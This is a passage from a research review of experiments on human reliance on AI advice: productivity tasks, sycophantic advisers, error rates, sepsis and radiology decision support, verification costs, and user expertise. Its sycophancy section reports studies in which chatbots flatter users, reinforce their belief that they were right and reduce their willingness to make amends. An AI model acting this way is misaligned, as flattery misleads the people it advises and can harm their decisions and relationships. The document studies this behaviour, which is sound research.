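People improved on the weaker models' output, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model produced alone. Merali suggests that users stop at a fixed standard of quality, or edit very good drafts down towards their own level. Laziness is a poor explanation, because pasting in a strong model's answer would have been quick and would often have doubled the worker's pay. Perhaps workers did not recognize a good answer, or did not give the model enough information to produce one. The average grades don't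 show whether workers edited good drafts badly or never obtained them, and the two problems would need different remedies.

The translators' grades did rise with better models, so flat quality is not a general rule. This may be because a translation is often usable as the model writes it, whereas a business report may need more assembly. The flat trend is also an estimate, and noise could mask a small rise. Newer models differ from older ones in style as well as capability, so a comparison of 13 models does not isolate capability as strictly as it seems to.

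Both experiments used process measures (time spent and expert grades of the submitted work). No client lost money by acting on a mistake in a report. Participants had clear instructions and a short task, while people in a job must also decide what needs doing and when to consult AI, and they face the consequences of their errors. Even the second experiment's main result, a 146% rise in earnings per minute, depends on where the bonus threshold was. The models also had little access to tools, so the small gains on tasks that needed tools are a poor guide to how present-day agents would perform.

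Merali extrapolates from these tasks to a gain of about 20% in US productivity over ten years. This estimate assumes that workers use the time saved on short paid tasks to produce more elsewhere, but the survey of workers' time savings gave reason to doubt this.

### Advisers that agree with the user

In 2025, a sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed a trial that did not measure users' welfare. Several experiments have since tested the effects of sycophancy, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

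Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other experiment, where people read about an invented conflict.

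Neither experiment had an arm without AI, so the difference could arise because the sycophantic chatbot hardened people's views, the other chatbot softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues also measured whether people intended to apologize, not whether they did, which falls short of even a process measure.

The longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging adviser or to no AI for three weeks. Those with an adviser had 12 conversations about personal matters. By the end, people with the sycophantic adviser rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral adviser. They were also almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. However, they spent no less time with other people, and the adviser's style did not affect how good or bad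 they felt in general.

Social satisfaction is part of a user's welfare, so this study did measure an outcome, but the finding needs some caution. The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. On three of their four primary measures, including how well people felt understood by other humans, the sycophantic adviser had no clear effect compared with the neutral one. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreement is most likely to do harm. The arm without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the drop in satisfaction is relative to using a neutral AI, not to using no AI.

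*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare AI advice with no advice, and its result was more reassuring. About 1,500 people each worked through ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in shares or estimating a tax bill. For each task, they said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with an assistant prompted to make them feel confident in their leaning. They then made their final choice, often with a few dollars at stake.

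The outcome of interest was the gap between opposed users:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic prompt doubled this bias to 59 points and weakened the narrowing, but the gap did not grow beyond its size without AI. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the gap would grow, as it should if sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

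Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the arguments and allow for the degree of flattery they have come to expect. Two of their findings fit this. Regular AI users converged more than infrequent users, and the ordinary assistant raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. On the other tasks, a smaller gap between people is not obviously an improvement, since people with different values may have good reason to choose differently. The experiment measured decisions, which are a process measure, and it also gives some evidence on whether those decisions were right.

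Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison arm. Suppose opposed users end up 10 points apart without AI, 8 with an ordinary assistant and 9 with a very sycophantic one. Researchers comparing the two assistants would correctly conclude that sycophancy drives people apart, while those comparing either assistant with no AI would correctly conclude that AI brings people together. Where the experiments can be compared directly, they consistently show that making an adviser more sycophantic leaves people closer to where they started.

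There may still be a real disagreement about personal conflicts. An assistant that helps with a tax bill can supply facts the user lacks. In a quarrel, it gets only the user's account, so it has less information with which to correct the user, and the user may be less inclined to discount its praise. A few minutes' chat about an investment also cannot show what happens to friendships over three weeks. To test whether an ordinary assistant does harm in personal conflicts, a trial would need to compare an ordinary assistant, a less sycophantic one and no AI on personal matters, with participants in every arm reporting on their relationships throughout.

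### Setting the number and kind of errors

In experiments that set an AI's error rate directly, users trusted the AI less when it was wrong more often, but only under some conditions.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The study randomly varied whether the tool got one, three or five wrong, and whether the errors fell on the easiest or the hardest diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the diagram they needed. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what using the tool was worth to them.

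Average bids to use the tool fell from 27 cents after a demonstration with one error to 24 after three errors and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same as in the demonstration, the expected reward would have fallen from 45 cents to 25, more than three times as much as bids fell. This comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own requests and may have expected to do better or worse than the demonstration. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids detectably more than errors on hard ones. Bids measure willingness to use a tool, which is a form of rate of use.

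People in that experiment saw a summary of the tool's errors, which most users don't get. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. During the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which assistant to trust.

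A clinician may find out weeks later whether the advice was right, or never, so an experiment that varies the error rate and gives instant feedback will overstate how well users would adjust in a clinic. How researchers produce the errors also matters. A model instructed to argue for a falsehood may be more persuasive than one that makes a mistake without being told to, but Jones and colleagues found that their model sometimes struggled to defend a wrong answer coherently. In that case the always-wrong arm differed in the quality of its arguments as well as in its error rate. Like the bids, these results concern whether people follow advice. Deliberately introducing errors into the care of real patients would need a much stronger justification than introducing them into a quiz.

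### Recommending, warning and staying silent

Researchers can also keep a model's predictions fixed and change how directly it advises. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did this with a model that estimates the risk of death under different combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In the records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help.

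The researchers wrote up six complex cases and gave them to 228 critical-care physicians. Each physician saw one form of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. For one randomly chosen case, they had no advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| Form of advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
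|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. The researchers had expected the less directive forms to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more to work out for themselves. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians tended to choose a plan close to it, and those nearby plans were often good. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient.

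This is limited evidence, because no form of advice differed significantly from no advice. Physicians also picked the recommended treatment more often whether it was good or bad, so there was some over-reliance. The outcome was a process measure, a panel's opinion of decisions on written cases, so the study cannot show whether any patient would have lived longer.

Trial arms can also differ in whether the AI withholds answers it is unsure of. This is awkward to test because withholding doubtful answers changes both the amount of advice users see and its accuracy. Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is right on 80. If it withholds its 30 least confident answers, of which 17 are right and 13 wrong, users see 70 answers with an error rate of 10% instead of 20%. A third arm, in which software hides 30 answers at random, would separate the two effects, because users would still see 70 answers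 but the error rate would stay at about 20%.

Withholding a prediction may itself influence the user. A message that the AI's prediction is uncertain could warn a doctor that the case is hard, while an empty box might look like a software fault, so a trial should fix the wording as carefully as the threshold for withholding. There is some reason to expect withholding to help. Uncertain predictions misled the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues, and hiding those predictions might have prevented the harm, provided the radiologists did not then trust the remaining ones too much.

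## Verification cost: making advice cheaper or dearer to check

Verification cost is the effort it takes to check an AI's advice. It can differ greatly between two arms of a trial even when the advice is the same, for example if the assistant displays the lines of the patient's record on which the advice rests in only one arm. Verification cost differs from task difficulty, which is the effort it takes to do the job without the AI. Someone may need ten minutes to find a route through a large maze but only seconds to see that a proposed route goes through a wall. Verification cost also differs from how trustworthy the advice looks, since a confident tone may persuade users that they needn't check but doesn't make checking any quicker. It is also separate from the price of the tool, which is due whether or not anyone checks the advice.

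A citation takes a second to open, but finding the relevant paragraph in a long guideline may take ten minutes, so a trial that counted only clicks would underestimate the effort of checking. A fluent explanation can take a minute to read and verify nothing, because it contains nothing the user could compare with another source. A laboratory test takes the doctor little effort and may settle the matter, but somebody has to pay for it. Even if the patient pays, a considerate doctor will count the fee as a cost of checking.

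 points out that in many decision-support settings an independent check is effectively impossible at the moment of decision, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can quickly look a fact up.

### The cost-benefit account of over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that over-reliance is often a choice. In their cost-benefit account, people weigh the effort of doing a task or checking the AI against the ease of accepting its answer, which is sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues model a similar idea mathematically. The cost-benefit account could explain why earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by giving a figure for each ingredient, checking the list is about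 as much work as guessing the total.

The researchers tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a careful look would reveal the error. The highlighting made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in the largest mazes, on a 50×50 grid, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones.

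The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions (left, up, right and so on). People accepted wrong answers more often with the directions than with the highlighting, and about as often as with no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. These two comparisons are weaker than the first because the researchers recruited the new groups later and compared them with participants from earlier studies, instead of randomly assigning people to explanations.

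In the fourth study, 114 people each did half of their mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and half for $0.50, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. A bonus changes how much money a person misses out on by making a mistake, not how much effort checking takes, but the account predicts that both have an effect.

In the fifth study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer to earn 100 credits and doing it with an explanation to earn fewer. The computer adjusted the next offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

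The first four studies measured only whether people accepted wrong answers, so we can only infer, though plausibly, that people accepted fewer because they checked more. Mazes also suit this account unusually well because a route through a wall is an obvious error, and an AI's explanation of a diagnosis rarely contains one as obvious.

### What an easier check should change

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time AI saves, predicts that easier checks and a more accurate AI have different effects. A simple version of the argument shows why. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, an undetected error costs L, and a minute of checking costs w. After t minutes, a check has missed a share e^(−kt) of the errors, where a larger k means that the advice is easier to check. The user wants to minimize

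w·t + q·L·e^(−kt)

The best checking time is t = ln(qkL/w)/k, or zero if that is negative. If the user checks at all, the share of answers that are wrong and go undetected is then w/(kL), which does not depend on q. With w = 1 and L = 100, the results are:

| | AI's error rate | Ease of checking, k | Minutes of checking | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2% |
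| More accurate AI | 5% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Easier checks | 10% | 1 | 2.3 | 1% |

When the AI is more accurate, users spend less time checking, so as many errors get through as before. Making checks easier lets fewer errors through and can also save time, but not always. If the AI is wrong only 3% of the time, making checks easier by doubling k raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 1.1 minutes, because checking was barely worthwhile before and is now more so. Researchers therefore can't tell from checking time alone whether a trial has made checking easier. The argument assumes that users know the AI's error rate, and the exact result fails if errors become easier or harder to find as the check goes on.

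### Levers that a trial can assign

| Lever | What becomes cheaper or dearer | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted evidence | Finding the relevant passage | Attention to everything else |
| Source links | Finding a source | How credible the answer looks |
| Evidence before the answer | Reaching the answer without passing the evidence | How strongly the answer sways the user |
| Time allowance | Spending minutes on one case | Accuracy without AI, stress |
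| Subsidized test | Paying for proof | Care that has nothing to do with the AI |
| Second reader | The first reader's own effort | The first reader's sense of responsibility |
| Required first judgement | Accepting advice without thinking | Willingness to accept good advice |

Requiring users to make their own judgement first leaves the AI's advice as hard to check as before, but makes accepting it blindly take more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that forced users to think, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appeared. These measures reduced reliance on both wrong and right advice.

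A subsidy for testing may affect only some users. Suppose a conclusive test costs $5, a wrong treatment costs $100, and the decision-maker bears both costs. The test is worth buying if they think the AI has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Halving the price lowers that threshold to 2.5%, so the subsidy changes the decision only for people who put the chance between 2.5% and 5%. None of the experiments in this section randomized the price of a test, the time allowance or a second reader.

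### Measuring what users actually spend

A trial sets how much effort it takes to check advice, and users decide how much checking to do. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) recommends logging searches, opened sources and the time to a first and a final judgement, and recording whether the check was required or voluntary. In a clinic, researchers could also count the tests that doctors order after seeing the advice. Trattner warns that these logs do not prove that users understood the documents they opened or spent the time thinking.

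Asking people whether they check advice is cheaper than logging their checks. *Alignment Debt* (2025) used a survey to measure whether people verify AI answers and how many sources they consult, but respondents may overstate how much they check. Even a logged check may do little to prevent over-reliance. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet over-reliance remained, and some participants checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. It helps to record which source people used and, where the researchers know the right answer, whether the check found the error.

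Few studies vary how easy advice is to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots that advise on behalf of an organization, such as an airline or a hospital. They separate scepticism, verification and reliance, since a user may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. In their reading, cues that make checking easier, such as sources, have more reliable effects than general warnings that the AI can make mistakes.

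### When the evidence is one click away

Two experiments directly recorded whether people checked the AI's advice. In one, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The researchers varied whether the AI was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. When the AI gave no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Agreement with right answers was 67% without links and 73% with them.

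Yet 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. That gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so links may also change how trustworthy advice looks, apart from making it easier to check.

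In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents that opened with a click. For each claim, they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Easier access may explain the difference from the previous experiment, but the tasks also differed, and these participants knew they were checking facts.

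This experiment randomly assigned who got an explanation, so its effect on checking is clearer. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55–57% of those given a written explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used wrong verdicts. Perhaps they summarized the documents well enough to replace some of the reading, but with about 70 people in each arm, the experiment could have missed a modest rise in over-reliance.

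### Evidence, answers and explanations

Another approach is to show the evidence and leave out the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of help for people judging whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences about which its fact-checking AI was unsure. Search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone.

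In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and a version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A short trial with beginners could therefore lead to recommending help that experienced users don't need.

Trattner reports a randomized comparison of two AI assistants, one that gives the answer first and one that gives the evidence first. 
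The study had 552 American adults practise on ten health claims, using one of the assistants or sources alone. The evidence-first assistant revealed its answer only after people had committed to a judgement. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and if anything slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.62 to 1.00).

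That comparison measured what people had learned, not how much they checked. The assistant was also always right, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. The two versions differed in order, feedback and chances to revise an answer, so even a clear difference in results would have been hard to attribute to seeing the evidence first.

The format of an explanation may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to no AI or to one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 written cases with scans. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses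 did not do significantly better than those without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians spot the AI's errors, but their results only partly support this. The prompt that produced the reasoning also made GPT-4 more accurate (80%, compared with 75% for the short answer), so some of the gain may come from better advice. On cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time with the short answer. Only the list of five did clearly worse, with 63–80% following its first suggestion. The experiment measured diagnoses and agreement with the AI, but did not record what the radiologists checked.

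### Paying people to think for themselves

If checking is too much effort, an employer could pay for the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a simple rule for when a rational person accepts the AI's answer:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of solving the task, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1.2 pence, the last term is 0.2. Someone who would be right 80% of the time will then accept advice from an AI that is right only 60% of the time.

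A bonus θ for solving the task correctly without accepting the AI's answer changes the rule to

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

In this example, a bonus of 1.5 pence would exactly offset the effort. A bonus that is too large makes people reject good advice. If the ordinary reward falls to 3 pence and the bonus is also 3 pence, the right-hand side becomes 1.2, and the person should not accept even a perfect AI's advice.

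The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the task themselves. In one arm, participants earned 6 pence for any correct answer. In the second, they earned 3 pence plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for solving correctly. In the third, they earned 3 pence plus a bonus of 6 pence, but the bonus applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

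| How often people accepted the AI's answer | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which people usually do better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Images on which the AI usually does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |

Both bonuses reduced reliance on poor advice, but they reduced reliance on good advice more. Some people chose to solve an image themselves to collect the bonus, then entered the AI's answer without checking it, and a few said so.

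The paper reports a small rise in accuracy with the targeted bonus, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and treats it as highly significant, which is doubtful. The difference is 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people in each arm would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, not the reported 5.04. The method of weighting participants seems to have overstated the precision. The fall in reliance is large enough to be credible despite this problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, paid participants for correct answers however they reached them, which gave no reason to reject good advice.

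### Checking costs in live use

None of these experiments made advice easier or harder to check in live use and then measured an outcome for a recipient. Their participants worked on mazes, images, factual claims and written cases. None of the 18 studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues appears to have done so either, and the reviewers describe direct studies of organizations' chatbots in real settings as rare. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, but the case for making advice easier to check currently rests on process measures.

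A subsidized test would be a natural place to start, because clinics already record the tests they order and can follow up their patients. But a cheaper test may improve care even when there is no AI advice to check. The trial would therefore need to vary the price with and without the AI, as in these invented results:

| Treatment failures | Test at full price | Subsidized test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
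| Without AI | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| With AI | 11% | 7% | −4 points |

The subsidy prevents four failures per 100 patients when clinicians have the AI and two per 100 when they don't. Only the difference of two, the interaction, could come from making the AI's advice easier to check. Researchers who ran only the two AI arms would attribute all four to better checking.

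## User expertise: task skill, checking skill and familiarity with AI

How much users gain from AI advice, or from an easier way to check it, may depend on their expertise. For example, an easy test of the advice is of little use to someone who can't tell when to order it. Expertise here includes task skill, checking skill and familiarity with AI. Familiarity with AI means knowing what to tell a model and where models tend to fail.

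Suppose an AI suggests a diagnosis and a drug for a child with a rash, but the dose is ten times too high. An experienced dermatologist has the most task skill but may miss the error because they rarely prescribe this drug to children. A pharmacist could not have diagnosed the rash but notices the dose at once. A newly qualified doctor who uses chatbots every day is less skilled at both diagnosis and checking doses, but knows to give the model the child's weight, so the model may not suggest the wrong dose at all. A trial that measured expertise only by years of practice would rank the dermatologist first, which could wrongly suggest that they are the safest user.

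Real data also show that groups with similar task skill can differ in checking skill. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people recruited online, on decisions about tutoring. On the questions that the AI got wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly when they worked without AI, but the lay people made significantly more mistakes when both groups saw the AI's answer. The tutors lost this advantage when the answer came with written reasoning alone, so their checking skill depended on how the AI presented its advice.

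### Stratifying on expertise or randomizing training

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to become cardiologists, but they can sort people by skill before the trial and randomize the AI within each group, which is called stratifying. They can also measure skill beforehand without sorting people, or randomize training.

| Design | What the trial can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
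| Stratify by skill, randomize AI | The AI's effect in each skill group | Whether skill causes the difference between groups |
| Measure skill first, randomize AI | How the AI's effect varies with the score | Whether skill causes the variation |
| Give everyone AI, randomize training | The effect of training on people who have AI | Whether the training would help without AI |
| Randomize both AI and training | Whether training changes the AI's effect | Whether years of practice would do the same |

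Skill should be measured before anyone uses the AI, partly because use may change it. (Wang and Baiocchi use "skilling effect" for the difference between losing an AI after using it and never having had it.) Measuring skill afterwards can also create a false pattern. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors saw 260 simulated patients, with or without an AI assistant. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without. The researchers then scored each doctor's ability on the unassisted cases, about ten per doctor, which were also the comparison arm.

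Two equally able doctors might both get seven of ten cases right with the AI. Without it, one might by luck get eight of ten right and the other five. The first would then look able and slightly harmed by the AI, while the second would look weak and greatly helped. Measuring skill with a separate test before the trial would avoid this.

Even with a good measure, "experts gained less" may say more about the cases than about the experts. These invented results show the share of cases that people get right:

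| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, easy cases | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Experts, easy cases | 96% | 98% | 2 points |
| Novices, hard cases | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Experts, hard cases | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

On the easy cases, the AI halves everyone's errors, but experts gain less than novices because they made only four errors per hundred cases without it, which is a ceiling effect. On the hard cases, experts gain more than novices, perhaps because they are better at recognizing a good suggestion. AI would therefore appear to narrow the gap between novices and experts in a trial with only easy cases and to widen it in a trial with only hard ones.

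Differences between skill groups also do not always replicate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians with more experience of skin microscopy gained slightly more from the AI's explanations (correlation 0.2, 116 participants). A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a correlation of −0.08 among 61 dermatologists, although the explanations still helped on average. Correlations from samples of this size can differ by that much by chance, so it remains unclear whether more experienced clinicians gain more from explanations.

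### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

The best evidence that the same tool can help skilled users and harm others comes from a trial that measured a real outcome. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses, such as poultry farms and fast-food shops. They stratified the owners by gender and past business performance, then gave about half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others received a business guide, which almost nobody used. In four surveys over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profits, which the researchers combined into one index.

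On average, the assistant had no detectable effect (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.06 to 0.16). But among owners who had started below the median, performance fell by 0.09 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.15), or about 8% of revenue or profit. Among those who had started above it, performance rose by 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. The interval for this gain includes zero, so the harm is better established than the benefit. The effect was 0.27 standard deviations larger for high performers than for low performers, and 0.23 (0.02 to 0.42) in the most conservative check.

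Otis and colleagues found no sign that high performers asked the assistant better questions than low performers did. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and a statistical model could not predict an owner's group from the owner's questions or the AI's answers. Each owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in what they did with them. Low performers with the assistant were 11.8 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising. High performers described more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or selling a new car-wash detergent.

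This looks like a difference in checking skill, but the analysis was exploratory and relied on the owners' descriptions. A healthy business can absorb a discount that might ruin a struggling one, so low performers could have done worse even if they judged the advice equally well. Past performance also reflects capital, location and luck. Prior use of ChatGPT, a crude measure of familiarity with AI, made no detectable difference to the effect.

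The estimates and the explanation changed across revisions, but the direction of the result did not. In the first version, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) reported a gain of just over 20% for high performers and a loss of roughly 10% for low performers, and attributed the loss to low performers asking for help with harder tasks. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a possible gain of over 15% for high performers and a loss of nearly 10% for low performers, with a gap of just over 0.20 standard deviations between the groups. It keeps the later explanation, that owners chose different advice.

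### Why good models gave lay users little help

Members of the public had a similar problem choosing among suggestions in an experiment by Bean and colleagues. The models did well when they worked through medical scenarios without a user, but people using them did not. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. Having a model made no significant difference to whether people chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

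The conversations show two places where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 66–73% |
| User's final answer | below 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from what people told the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone more familiar with AI might have known to give all the important details. But the models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

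The second loss was larger and looks more like weak checking skill. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Besides medical knowledge, a strategy for checking suggestions might help. One user held back some symptoms and later used them to test the model's suggestions.

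Bean and colleagues did not include a group of clinicians, so the experiment cannot show how much expertise would have helped. The participants also acted out written scenarios rather than describing their own illnesses. The models date from 2024, and a newer model that asks for missing symptoms might prevent much of the loss caused by incomplete descriptions, but it would not necessarily help users recognize the right answer.

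### Experts and wrong advice

Experienced users resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they are far from immune. The classic evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of correct readings:

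| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The least and most experienced radiologists were within three points of each other when the AI's suggestion was right and 26 points apart when it was wrong. The average gap therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. It would be about 5 points if 10% of suggestions were wrong and 12 points if 40% were. If the gap without AI were 8 points, a tool with the lower error rate would narrow it and one with the higher rate would widen it, even though the radiologists responded to each suggestion the same way with both tools. Sánchez treats findings of this kind as preliminary because they come from small or simulated studies.

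A newer experiment in dermatology seems to show much stronger resistance among doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. When a language model explained the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong. Without an explanation, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The AI was right on ten of every twelve images, so lay people gained 7.7 points on average with the explanations. At the same rates of gain and loss, an AI that was wrong more than about 39% of the time would have made them less accurate.

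The 153 primary care physicians in the same paper benefited whether or not the AI was right. But they had a much harder task, naming the condition from a photograph, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Bad advice could therefore lower their accuracy very little, so we can't conclude that they were better at rejecting it. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly.

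The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which makes for a fairer comparison. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that the students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced physicians did. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the people who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. Both findings support a link between task skill and resistance to error, though skill was not randomly assigned in either case. The researchers did randomize when participants saw the advice, and both doctors and lay people did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement.

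### Can training protect users?

Training in how to use AI does not reliably protect doctors from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

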